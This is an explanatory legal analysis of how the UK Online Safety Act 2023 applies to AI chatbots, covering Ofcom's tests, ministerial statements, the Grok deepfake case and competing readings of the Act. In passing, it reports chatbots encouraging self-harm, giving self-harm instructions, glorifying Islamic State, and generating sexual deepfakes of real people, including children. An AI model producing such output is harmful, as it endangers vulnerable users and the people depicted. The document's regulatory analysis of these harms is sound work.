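# AI chatbots under the UK Online Safety Act: how the Online Safety Act Network, Carnegie UK and legal scholars classify them

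## What the Act regulates and who has analysed its reach

The Online Safety Act 2023 ("the Act") is a UK law that requires providers of certain internet services to reduce the risks to their users from illegal content and content harmful to children. It became law on 26 October 2023, six years after the government first proposed such a law, and is enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom. Its drafters had social media, search engines and pornography sites in mind. Although ChatGPT had been available for nearly a year when the Act became law, the Act does not define "chatbot". Lawyers, campaigners, Ofcom and the government have since disagreed about how far it applies to chatbots that generate their own replies. In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers powers to extend the Act.

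Children use AI chatbots more than adults do. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about two thirds of adults use them, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) followed the death of a US teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot that played a Game of Thrones character. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) mentioned reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm or suicide.

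Suppose a 15-year-old in Leeds asks a chatbot about self-harm and it replies with instructions. If another teenager had posted the same words on a forum, the forum's provider would have needed systems designed to keep children away from such posts. If the words had been on a web page that Google listed, Google would have owed a somewhat lighter duty about the search result. But the chatbot composed the words for one reader. Nobody posted them, and they may not have been on any web page. The chatbot's provider may have breached a serious duty or none at all, depending on how the chatbot works and whose reading of the Act is right.

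### Three kinds of regulated service

Under section 3 of the Act, a user-to-user service is one on which a user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows such sharing, even if nobody uses it, and however little of the service's content comes from users. The internet lawyer Graham Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, points out that this definition covers dating services, online games, marketplaces, file-sharing sites and Wikipedia as well as Facebook and TikTok. He cites the government's estimate that 100,000 providers worldwide would fall within scope, and that four in five of the 25,000 UK providers had fewer than ten employees.

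Every such provider must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, taking account of the service's algorithms and functions. It must separately assess each kind of "priority" illegal content, which covers terrorism, child sexual abuse and other offences that Parliament listed. It must then take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, and swiftly take down any illegal content it knows about. Which measures are proportionate depends partly on the risk assessment's findings and partly on the provider's size and capacity. These duties have applied since March 2025, according to Woodhouse's House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

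If children are likely to use the service, its provider owes them more. Maeve Walsh (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a set of slides for practitioners, lays out three tiers of harmful content:

- "Primary priority" content is pornography, plus anything that promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Providers must run systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it.
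- "Priority" content includes bullying, violent material and abuse aimed at protected characteristics such as race or disability. The duty is to protect children in the age groups at risk.
- "Non-designated" content is a catch-all for other material that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. The duty is the same as for priority content.

A provider that allows primary priority content on its service must also check users' ages by a highly effective method. If its terms ban that kind of content for everyone, it does not have to run this check, but it must still keep the content away from children. The Leeds teenager's answer would count as primary priority content if the Act applied to it.

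A search service is, or includes, a search engine able to search more than one website or database. Its provider must also assess risks and protect users, but to a lower standard. It must minimise the risk that people encounter the worst material in search results, whereas a user-to-user provider must aim to prevent it. Many services combine a search engine with user-to-user features. Such a service usually counts as user-to-user, and its provider owes the search duties for the search engine and the user-to-user duties for the rest. It counts as a search service only if its user-to-user features are limited to a few exempt ones, such as email or comments on the provider's own material.

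The remaining kind of service publishes pornography itself rather than hosting what users upload. Cody Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, describes the obligations of these services as essentially a single duty to use highly effective age verification. This is almost the only part of the Act that covers material a service produces itself.

The Act covers foreign providers of user-to-user and search services if they have a significant number of UK users or if the UK is a target market. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to make third parties block the service. For a large AI company, the maximum fine would be hundreds of millions of pounds or more. Actual fines have been much smaller. The law firm Linklaters, in *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*, gives Ofcom's largest up to February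 2026 as £1.4 million, against the pornography company 8579 LLC.

### Three labels and two questions

Part 3 of the Act requires user-to-user and search services to assess and reduce risk, and lawyers call these requirements the safety duties. They largely concern particular types of content, so how they apply to a chatbot depends heavily on whether its answers count as user-generated content, search content or provider content. User-generated content is content that a user generates, uploads or shares on a service and that another user may encounter there. Search content is content that a user may encounter in or through the results of a search service. Provider content is content that the service itself publishes, and the Act has few rules on it unless it is pornographic.

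Whether the Act covers a chatbot involves two separate questions, whether it regulates the service and whether a particular output counts as regulated content. A social network that adds a chatbot is plainly a regulated service, because its users post things for each other to see, but the network does not necessarily have to assess and control what the chatbot tells a teenager in a private chat. Rei-Anderson holds that many existing chatbots fall within the Act's scope as services, but that the safety duties do not extend to the material they generate. Ofcom has read the Act more broadly for some chatbots, particularly those that one user makes and others can talk to.

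A standalone chatbot, offered as its own app or site, can fall outside the Act. If the teenager's chatbot talks only to her, cannot search across websites and cannot generate pornography, it is none of the three kinds of service the Act regulates, and its provider has breached no duty under it, however dangerous the answer was. If the chatbot also has a search function, its provider may well be in scope, but lawyers then have to argue about whether this answer, which the chatbot might have written without searching, is search content.

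### The duty of care and what became of it

Some critics of these distinctions had earlier proposed a law that would have needed fewer of them. In February 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former senior civil servant who had been a driving force behind the creation of Ofcom, began a series of blog posts on regulating social media. The charity Carnegie UK published the posts, including *Harm Reduction In Social Media* (Perrin and Woods, 2018). Woods and Perrin worked unpaid at first. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) records that Carnegie eventually bought out some of Woods' time from her university.

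They proposed a statutory duty of care, enforced by a regulator, under which platforms would have to "take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm" to their users (Woods and Perrin, 2019, *Internet Harm Reduction*). They modelled it on health and safety law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to look for hazards and deal with them, and Parliament did not try to list every hazard in advance. The Online Safety Act Network's *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act* (June 2024) traces that law's generality to a disaster at the Welsh mining village of Aberfan, which killed nearly 150 people. The safety legislation of the day protected workers in the mines, so it did not apply, because none of the dead was a mine worker. A law that names what it protects against can miss harms from other sources, which is roughly the complaint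 people now make about the Online Safety Act and chatbots.

Perrin argued in the Law Gazette that social networks are more like public places, such as offices, bars or theme parks, than like the publishers they are commonly compared to. A theme park's owner is responsible for the condition of the rides, but not for every remark one visitor makes to another. The duty of care would likewise apply to choices a company controls, such as how its recommendation system works, whether videos play automatically, what it rewards people for posting and how many staff handle complaints.

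Advocates of the duty of care say it regulates systems and not content. Takedown is hard to fit into this approach because it always concerns a specific post. The Network argues that even there, a regulator following the duty of care would examine the process: what the rules are, how the company trains its moderators, what error rate it tolerates and how appeals work. A company could get some decisions wrong and still satisfy the duty, because the test is the level of care across the whole service.

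Two parliamentary committees, the Labour Party and the children's charity NSPCC were among those that recommended duties of care after the 2018 posts, according to Carnegie UK's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper*. The government adopted the approach in its 2019 Online Harms White Paper. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary at the time, told a House of Lords inquiry in November 2026 that Woods and Perrin had persuaded him because a list of dos and don'ts for this industry goes out of date almost as soon as it is written (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

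Four years later, Parliament passed a hybrid that kept much of the original thinking. Section 1 of the Act sets the aim that services should be "safe by design", and the safety duties expressly apply to the design of functions and algorithms. But they apply only to the services that Parliament defined, and mostly by reference to the kinds of content that it listed. The Network told the Australian government that somebody must define the content before it is clear which rules, if any, apply. This makes the scheme poorly suited to harms that come purely from design. A provider must consider, in its children's risk assessment, features that affect how much children use the service. But duties about content are hard to apply to a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely child talking for six hours a night and never produces anything on the list.

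Under the general duty of care originally proposed, nobody would need to ask whether the Leeds teenager's answer was user-generated, search or provider content. The provider would have to show that it had foreseen such conversations and taken reasonable steps. But Woods and Perrin were writing about social media platforms, so Parliament would still have had to decide whether a standalone chatbot owed the duty. The Network later advised defining scope by the functions that create a risk, rather than by naming types of service as people currently understand them.

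Woods also thinks the drafting has shaped enforcement. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act specifically requires, and that she had wrongly assumed the regulator would go further without explicit direction. Wright thought the Act already allows more than Ofcom is prepared to do. The difference matters for chatbots because a regulator that relies on explicit provisions will find few that mention them.

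### Carnegie UK, the Network and the other analysts

Carnegie UK ended its online safety programme when the Act became law. Davidson (2023), in *Online safety and Carnegie UK*, explained that other organisations were better placed to make sure the legislation worked. The charity had already done some work on AI. Its *Online Safety Act Resource Page* lists a June 2023 paper by Woods on the metaverse and machine-generated content, and a submission to a Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

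The Online Safety Act Network ("the Network") started within days to continue the work, with Woods as its principal adviser and Maeve Walsh as its director. Walsh, a former civil servant, had joined the Carnegie effort in autumn 2018 and, as Bowie (2024) recounts in *Meet Maeve Walsh*, built up the informal alliance of charities and campaigners that became the Network's constituency. Reset, a former Carnegie partner, supported the new body. In 2024 Walsh said she would stay on "as long as somebody's going to fund me to do it." By March 2026 the Network included more than 80 organisations and individuals. In the middle of that year it was still signing statements under its original name, including one on Check My Ads that called for regulating chatbots as harmful products. By November it had become the Online Safety Network, the name Woods used before the Lords committee and the name on the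 new website Smith links to.

The Network's expert analysis is also advocacy. Woods and Walsh helped shape the law they interpret, and they campaign to strengthen it. Woods conceded "a certain amount of bias" to the Lords committee when defending the duty of care.

Smith is Of Counsel at the law firm Bird & Bird, writes the Cyberleagle blog, and addresses AI in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*. He has argued since at least 2020 that the Act's foundations are defective, and doubts that any list of amendments can repair them. His objection is nearly the opposite of the Network's. He argues that people subject to a law should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what it requires of them, and so should users whose speech a platform may restrict in order to comply. Woods likes a broad duty that adapts to new technology because its exact requirements aren't written down in advance,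 which is also what worries Smith.

Two other analysts have less history with the Act. Rei-Anderson, a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, argues that the Act's categories do not suit chatbots. Jonathan Hall KC approaches the Act as the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reports on how the UK's terrorism laws work in practice.

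## The case that the Act already covers many chatbots

### A technology-neutral law

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a peer asked the government whether the Online Safety Bill would apply to ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay replied for the government that the Bill was technology-neutral so that it would keep pace with new inventions. In his written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces, he said the Bill would cover companies that let users share content or interact, as well as search services and their AI features. He added that the output of AI "bots" would be in scope "where it interacts with user-generated content, such as on Twitter".

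On this view, the Act regulates what a service lets people do, whatever software it uses. A company that lets its users share content with each other owes the duties whether that content is holiday photos or a chatbot's poems. But Parkinson was asked whether ChatGPT or Bard was in scope, and he did not say. No part of his answer would cover a chatbot that talked to one person at a time and searched nothing.

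That September, Carnegie UK (2023) sounded more certain in its evidence to a Lords inquiry into large language models. In one clause of a list of bills, it wrote that the Online Safety Bill "has been confirmed to cover AI", without saying who had confirmed this or which kinds of AI it meant.

Carnegie UK argues more convincingly in the rest of its submission that existing laws apply to AI unless they contain a relevant exception. In 2018 it worked with Lord Stevenson of Balmacara on a parliamentary question about whether the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied to AI. The government answered that it did, because anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work, including machine learning software, must ensure that it is safe. The 1974 Act needed no amendment to cover AI. Smith, a critic of the Online Safety Act, likewise wrote in 2024 that people in a hurry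 to legislate for AI tend to overlook how far existing laws already cover it.

The comparison has limits. The 1974 duty applies to any article for use at work, whereas the Online Safety Act's duties apply only to services with particular functions, however a company builds them. Whether the Act covers a given chatbot therefore depends on details of the product, such as whether it has a share button.

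### Sharing with other users

Ofcom set out how it applies the definitions to chatbots in its open letter of November 2024. The week before, it had learned of a platform where users had made chatbots imitating dead children. The children included Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after viewing self-harm material online, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers murdered in 2023.

A service meets the user-to-user test in section 3 if content that one user generates, uploads or shares can reach another user through the service, regardless of who or what first composed it. An app therefore meets the test if it lets one user share a chatbot's text with another. Ofcom gave the example of a group chat in which several people talk to a bot at once, and added that the chatbot can be the main feature of the service or a small part of a social network.

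The words "by means of the service" limit the test. If someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot's answer on Instagram, Ofcom would regulate the post as if a human had written it, but sharing an answer on another service does not make the chatbot a user-to-user service.

Ofcom also counts a site as user-to-user if users can create their own chatbots and share them with others. Ofcom does not explain why in the letter, but presumably it is because one user supplies the character's name, picture and instructions, and other users encounter the result. Rei-Anderson reads the passage as referring to Character.AI, whose users build characters from prompts and images. The government had adopted the same position by August 2025, in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ofcom also claims that everything a user-made chatbot writes is user-generated content. This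 is much more contested, but the service can be in scope even if that claim is wrong.

### Live search

A tool meets the definition of a search engine in section 229 even if it searches only two websites. A shop's own search box does not meet it, because it searches only one site.

Ofcom applies this to two kinds of AI product. Some change or add to an existing search engine's results, for example by showing an AI summary above the usual links. Others fetch live results from the internet in their own app. Ofcom's example is a person who asks about their health and gets an answer drawn from medical advice sites and patient forums.

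The search test probably covers the chatbots that the most people use. Rei-Anderson points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have all been able to search the web for some time. A search service is one that "includes" a search engine, so a chatbot can qualify without searching every time. On the broad reading, adding web search brings a service under the Act, and the provider must assess the risks of that function even if many users never trigger it.

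The definition is about enabling a person to search, which leaves some doubt about chatbots. A user types a question, and the software decides whether to search, writes the query, reads the pages and summarises them. Ofcom evidently thinks the person is searching by means of the tool, but a provider could argue that the person has only asked a question and the machine has done the searching. Ofcom took no view on whether any specific provider's tool is a search service in its discussion paper on AI search, *The Era of Answer Engines*.

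It is also unclear whether the Act covers chatbots that search private databases. Ministers usually talk about live websites, but section 229, which Ofcom's tests follow, also covers databases, so a chatbot that queried several private ones might seem to qualify. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee apparently disagrees. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a letter of May 2026 in which the committee singled out chatbots that use closed databases as a gap in the Act. One could also argue that a model's training data is itself a collection of databases, which would bring in nearly every chatbot. Ofcom has not adopted this argument and instead distinguishes answers for which the chatbot searched from answers for which it did not.

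### Pornography

The Act can cover a chatbot that can generate pornography, even if it has no search function and does not connect users with each other. The provider must then use highly effective age checks. Ofcom describes this duty as covering images, video and audio, so a companion chatbot that only writes explicit messages appears to fall outside it.

SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that Ofcom has already opened an investigation into age checks at Novi Ltd, which provides a companion app. Novi's AI characters had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. But if pornography is the only reason an app is in scope, its provider has no duty under the Act to assess what the companion tells a user about suicide.

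Ofcom said in its December 2025 explainer that a chatbot is unregulated only if it meets none of the tests. This is the best argument for the broad reading, because providers of the large general-purpose chatbots have been adding functions, and adding just one that meets a test brings the chatbot under regulation.

### Eight examples

Ofcom named no products in the letter or the explainer, so most of these classifications are inferences from its tests.

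| Service | Does the Act regulate it? | Reason | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes, as user-to-user | Users make characters that other users can talk to | Few about the service; more about what the characters write |
| A group chat that includes a bot | Yes, as user-to-user | Members see each other's messages and the bot's replies | Few |
| ChatGPT with live search | Probably, as a search service | It retrieves pages from many websites | Whether the user or the software is searching |
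| ChatGPT without live search | No, if it also has no sharing and no pornography | It meets none of Ofcom's tests | A way to share chats or publish custom bots within the service would bring it in |
| Companion app with no sharing | No, if it also has no search | The user talks only to the bot | It must check ages if it can generate pornographic images, video or audio |
| Snapchat's My AI | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | Snapchat's users send each other messages and pictures | Whether the duties reach a private chat with the bot |
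| Grok inside X | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | Other users can see what the Grok account posts | Few about images posted on X |
| Standalone Grok app | Doubtful, except for age checks | It can generate pornography | Whether any search or sharing function brings it further into scope |

The ChatGPT rows describe two versions of the product, not two kinds of conversation. If the app includes a search engine, OpenAI is providing a search service even when the teenager in Leeds asks something the chatbot can answer without searching. Whether OpenAI owes her any duty over that answer is a separate question.

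### Ministers and Ofcom disagree

The government and Ofcom have given different accounts of the tests, which suggests that the tests are less clear than Ofcom's letter makes them look. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry after the Southport attacks of 2024 and published its report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, in July 2025. According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), the committee concluded that the Act was "already out of date" and did not adequately address generative AI. Its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, later told the Commons that ministers and Ofcom had given the inquiry conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI at all.

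She said this on 12 November 2025 while asking the minister, Kanishka Narayan, when the Act covers a chatbot's advice. Westminster Brief reproduces the exchange, in which Narayan replied that chatbots with live search and user-to-user engagement were in scope. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson objected that this left out one-to-one conversations, where some of the most acute harms occur. Ofcom had been less definite the day before. It admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, and its official Mark Bunting described the approach as "case by case", according to *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025).

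On 10 November, two days before the Commons exchange, a peer had asked about conversations in which the chatbot has not searched online. The minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered on 25 November, in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), that the Act regulates chatbots that let users share content and chatbots that search live websites. She did not say that it covers the conversations the peer had asked about. Two weeks later, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she gave the government's assessment of the case for regulating chatbots as search services and cited Ofcom's letter. The letter is the regulator's own reading of section 229, and a court could disagree with it, so the government's citation adds little independent support.

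Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, was much more confident. During the Lords committee stage of the Crime and Policing Bill, peers proposed amendments including a requirement for generative AI providers to assess whether people could use their services to create child sexual abuse material. Hanson resisted the amendments, arguing that they risked duplicating or undermining parts of the Online Safety Act. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records that Lord Bethell then thanked him for the reassurance that the Act captured all chatbots, and asked for Ofcom to confirm this to the House in writing. Hanson replied that in his assessment it captured "the vast majority".

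Bethell had a point, because if the Act already covered these services, the amendments were arguably redundant, and if it did not, Hanson's objection was much weaker. Ofcom's explainer does not support "all", and it gives no proportion to check "the vast majority" against. In a December 2025 debate on repealing the Act, the MP for Caerfyrddin said that Ofcom and the Secretary of State accepted that chatbots mostly fell outside it.

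Both claims may be defensible. Most well-known chatbots can search or share, which supports Hanson's view. The MP may be right if we count conversations instead, since many are private and answered without any search. Neither count tells a parent whether the Act covers a particular app. The *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* from Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, asks the government to publish urgently which chatbots the Act does not cover, and why.

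*UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (Hersey, 2025) reports that on 10 December Narayan invited MPs to tell him where the Act fell short on chatbots. By June 2026 he was saying that the Act places duties on "some AI chatbots" (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026), and the government was preparing to use new powers to bring in others.

### Grok, on X and off it

A case in January 2026 made it unusually easy to consider the parts of the broad reading separately, because xAI's chatbot Grok was available both in its own app and through an account on the social network X. On X, people were using it to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Within days, X told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the account creating intimate images.

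X is a user-to-user service, so its provider has to assess and reduce the risk that people will encounter illegal images there. Ofcom (2026) said in a statement on 3 February that it was investigating whether X had done enough about the spread of the images and had taken them down quickly. It did not open an investigation into xAI, and said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by xAI's standalone app. It explained that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally covered by the Act only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

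The law firm CMS, in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, understood Ofcom to mean that xAI's Grok has no user-to-user or search element and so falls outside the Act. But Ofcom separated whether a chatbot is in scope from whether a given image is, and said only that it could not act on the creation of illegal images "in this case". If the Grok app can search the web, it may well be a search service, but an image that Grok made without searching would still not be a search result. The two explanations lead to the same outcome for the deepfakes, but differ on whether xAI owes any search duties for the rest of what the app does.

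If two people typed the same request to the same chatbot, one on X and one elsewhere, and received the same illegal image, Ofcom could pursue the company only over the image on X. Even there, Ofcom was concerned with the image circulating on the platform. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a criminal offence, and at about the same time the law was extended to cover creation, making it an offence from 6 February to create or request such an image.

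Rei-Anderson observes that Ofcom's tone was notably more expansive in 2024 than in 2026. The basic tests for a regulated service had not changed, but in 2024 Ofcom was warning providers that they might be in scope, and by February 2026 it was explaining to an angry public why one of them largely was not. The Network did not treat the existing Act as sufficient. *Campaigners to meet UK lawmakers to discuss stronger online safety laws* (Hersey, 2026) reports that the Network arranged to meet parliamentarians on 26 January to present its ideas for strengthening the law.

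Ofcom's case against X has been slow, even though nobody seriously doubts that X is a regulated service. In an update of 14 October 2026 to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to the duties about illegal content. It had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts without verified ages could still see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside the children's duties without making findings on them. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision on the illegal images.

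## The case that a chatbot's answers escape the duties

On the narrower reading, which Rei-Anderson defends, a company can run a regulated service and owe no safety duty over what its chatbot writes. Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines illegal content as content that amounts to one of a range of offences, but on a user-to-user service the term covers only user-generated content, with a few exceptions. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, points out that section 60 limits content harmful to children in the same way. So if a chatbot's answer on a user-to-user service is not user-generated, the duties to prevent it or take it down do not apply, however dangerous it is. The limit in section 59 does not apply to search content.

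### User-generated content

Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets two conditions: that the content comes from a user and that it "may be encountered by another user". The first condition covers content made with "an automated tool applied by the user". Smith thinks this leaves no doubt that a platform has the same duties over a post someone wrote with generative AI as over one they wrote unaided.

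A bot also counts as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and it is "not controlled by or on behalf of the provider". Smith cites this clause to show that the drafters had thought about users that are not human. A spam bot that an outsider runs to reply to posts on X would count, but a bot that X controls would not. In 2023 Lord Parkinson assured peers that the Bill would cover bots that interact with user-generated content on Twitter, but he did not mention the condition about control.

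Winston Taylor argues that whoever applies a tool generates the content made with it, even if someone else controls the tool. A shop that uses an outside supplier's chatbot to answer customers on its Facebook page would therefore have generated the replies itself. The same reasoning seems to apply to a user who prompts a chatbot, so the answer is arguably her content. That makes the first condition easier to meet than it looks. A private chat usually fails the second condition, because only the user who wrote the prompt sees the answer. If she shares the answer with other users of the service, it becomes user-generated content.

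### User-made chatbots

The main dispute is about platforms where one user creates a character and others talk to it in private. Ofcom said in its open letter that "any text, images or videos" these chatbots create are user-generated content. Rei-Anderson calls this questionable, because another user cannot encounter a message that stays in a chat between one user and a bot.

Rei-Anderson's objection works if the person chatting generates the content. But the character's creator is also a user. If the creator generated the words by applying the platform's tool, the person chatting is "another user" and the content meets both conditions. This is probably Ofcom's best argument, and Rei-Anderson does not address it. Its weakness is that the creator may have written three lines of description months earlier and know nothing about the conversation. It is a stretch to say that he applied a tool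 to answer a message he never saw, when someone else typed the message and the company's model produced the reply.

Ofcom could argue instead that the character is a user. It would have to show that the provider does not control the bot, which is difficult. Rei-Anderson describes how providers shape a chatbot's behaviour through hidden settings, default instructions and automatic moderation of inputs and outputs. Ofcom would also have to show that the bot interacts with user-generated content. The private messages it receives count as such content only if another user may encounter them, and the only other possible user is the bot, so that argument is circular. Perhaps the creator's description of the character would be enough to meet this requirement.

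Treating the character as a user would also have a strange effect on voice calls. Section 55 exempts live speech between two users of a service if nothing accompanies it except details such as a user name. If the character were a user, a teenager's spoken conversation with it could be exempt, while the same conversation in writing would not be.

Even on the narrow reading, the name, picture and description that a character's creator uploads are user-generated content if other users can see them. The platform therefore has duties over a character that imitates a dead child, the kind of case that prompted Ofcom's letter, if the character's profile is illegal or harmful to children. The Act's wording does not clearly support Ofcom's broader claim about everything the character later writes, and only a court can settle the question.

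### Search content

Section 57, in Part 3 of the Act, defines search results as the content a search engine presents to someone who has made a search request. Search content also includes the pages people reach by clicking on those results, but excludes paid advertisements and certain material from news publishers.

A model that searches the web usually writes its own summary of what it finds. Rei-Anderson holds that the regulated content is, at most, what the chatbot finds through the search. Winston Taylor reads the definition more broadly and notes that it is not limited to copies of other people's material. Part 12 of the Act, *Interpretation and final provisions* (2024), offers something to each side:

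- To identify who provides a search service, section 226 describes a search engine's operations as those that let users make search requests and "generate responses to those requests". That sounds a lot like writing a summary.
- For the rules on content-scanning technology, section 231 defines the relevant content of a search service as the content of the websites and databases that it can search. That leaves out anything the search engine composes itself.

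Neither definition applies to section 57. The section's wording supports Winston Taylor's position, since a summary is content and the search tool presents it to the user. Smith also thinks that if a regulated search engine uses AI, its AI-driven features are in scope along with the rest.

An answer is harder to classify when the chatbot writes it partly from web pages it has found and partly from its training. Ofcom's distinction between what a chatbot makes with and without searching is easy to apply to a generated image, but the Act has no rule for dividing a paragraph that draws on both.

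Rei-Anderson also doubts that a search request is "made by the user" when the chatbot searches on the user's behalf. Section 57 partly answers this doubt, because it covers searching "by any means", including speech. Someone who asks a chatbot when the nearest pharmacy closes has made a search request in the ordinary sense, even though the software wrote the query. It is less clear that a user makes one by telling the chatbot that she feels awful and wants to talk, even if the chatbot then looks something up. Narayan wrote in December 2025 that chatbots with search capabilities would be caught because they answer "by actively searching the live web", as Parallel Parliament records, but he was describing a type of service and did not say which of its answers count.

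A company might also argue that it has no search engine of its own. Under section 229, a service does not include a search engine if whoever controls the engine does not control the rest of the service. Winston Taylor asks whether AI companies control the search function they rely on or are merely customers of someone else's. A chatbot company that buys its results from Google could say that Google controls the search engine. But the chatbot company controls the model that writes the response, and section 226 treats generating responses as part of running a search engine. Baroness Boycott told the Lords that some companies argue generative AI is a search service and so completely in scope, while others argue the opposite (debate on Parallel Parliament).

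### Provider content and the exception for pornography

An answer that is neither user-generated nor search content is, in practice, the provider's own. Section 55 of the Act defines "provider content" solely to exempt users' comments and reviews about it. The definition includes material published through an automated tool that the provider makes available on the service, which fairly describes a company's own chatbot. But the Act imposes no safety duty on provider content as such.

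Winston Taylor applies this to AI accounts that Meta runs on Instagram. The output of an account that the provider controls is not user-generated, whether a chatbot or a person produces it. Section 227 supports this, because a provider's staff and contractors do not count as users while they are doing its business. If a public post by a provider's chatbot is provider content, the exemption for comments on such content, read literally, could have the awkward result of exempting users' abusive replies to the post.

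Under the narrow reading, a social network still has to give its chatbot some thought. Winston Taylor accepts that the tool's existence may belong in the risk assessment. If users are likely to post illegal images that the chatbot makes for them, as happened with Grok on X, the network has to deal with those posts, and making the tool safer is one way to do so.

In the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Parliament wrote a rule that covers a chatbot's private answers when they are pornographic. Section 79 applies to pornographic content that an automated tool generates "in response to a prompt by a user", even if it is "only visible or audible to that user" and however briefly it appears. The definition of user-generated content has no such wording and requires a second user. This is good evidence for the narrow reading, since it is hard to say that Parliament overlooked private prompts when the same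 Act deals with them.

The resulting duty is still only to check ages and, under section 81, to keep a written record of how the provider does so. Under section 79, an explicit conversation in text alone triggers none of these duties, even if it includes emojis.

### One answer under the three labels

Suppose the 15-year-old in Leeds is on a social network with a built-in chatbot that can search the web, so that the Act regulates both the network and its search function. She asks the chatbot about self-harm in a private chat, and it gives her instructions. Which duty applies depends on where the words in the answer came from and who else can see them.

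| How the answer came about | Likely label | The provider's duty over the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own chatbot wrote it from its training | Provider content | None |
| The chatbot searched, found the instructions on a forum and summarised them | Probably search content | To minimise the risk that children encounter such material |
| The chatbot searched for helplines but wrote the instructions from its training | Unclear | Depends on whether the whole reply counts as a search result |
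| A character that another user had made wrote it | User-generated content for Ofcom, but probably not for Rei-Anderson | On Ofcom's view, to run systems designed to prevent children from encountering it |
| She posted the chatbot's answer in a group on the network | User-generated content once posted | To protect other children who might see the post |

The instructions could be identical in every row, and the girl may be unable to tell which row applies to her. The provider might not know either, unless it records when the chatbot searched and what it used. There is also a perverse incentive, because a company could escape its search duties over answers about self-harm by turning off web search whenever a conversation touched on the subject, even if the model's unaided answers were more dangerous.

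### Would the duties fit?

Rei-Anderson's second argument would matter even if every answer counted as regulated content. He holds that the Act is built around limiting the spread of illegal and harmful material. A user-to-user provider's risk assessments must consider its algorithms and "how easily, quickly and widely content may be disseminated". A chatbot's private answer goes to only one person, so much of that assessment has no obvious application.

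The word "algorithms" in the rules on risk assessment might help bring a chatbot's answers within the duties, since a language model is an algorithm in the ordinary technical sense. Rei-Anderson counts 22 uses of "algorithm" in the Act and no definition. He suggests that the references to dissemination point to the everyday meaning, the methods by which a social platform decides what to show people. But the Act also uses the word more broadly. Section 79 refers to an "automated tool or algorithm" that generates content from a user's prompt, and section 226 uses the same phrase for something that generates content. It would be odd for the word to cover generating content in those sections but only ranking it in the rules on risk assessment.

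Other definitions also weaken the argument from dissemination. Under section 236, content includes anything communicated through an internet service "whether publicly or privately". Under section 234, harm can arise from the nature of the content alone, however it spread. Harm can also build up when one person repeatedly encounters the same kind of content, which fits months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A provider could therefore write a sensible risk assessment for a chatbot under the existing wording, if the chatbot's answers were regulated content.

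Rei-Anderson's point is stronger about what the provider must do next. Taking down a post protects everyone who has not yet seen it, but taking down a private answer does little, because the only person it could harm has already read it. Winston Taylor thinks Ofcom's suggested takedown system and complaints mechanism are not well tailored to chatbots and almost certainly not enough. The firm suggests looking at what livestreaming services do, since they too must deal with material as it appears. It adds that warning users about a chatbot's accuracy in small print would not satisfy the duties.

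### Whose state of mind?

Illegal content in a chatbot's answers is also hard to identify, because a provider has to judge whether content amounts to an offence, and many offences depend on what a person intended or knew. In January 2024, Hall described posing as an ordinary member of the public to test chatbots, one of which "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State", but no crime had taken place. TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation* quotes him as saying that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to find a person legally responsible for what a chatbot generates. He thought the Act was unsuited to sophisticated generative AI, as opposed to bots that give scripted replies under human control.

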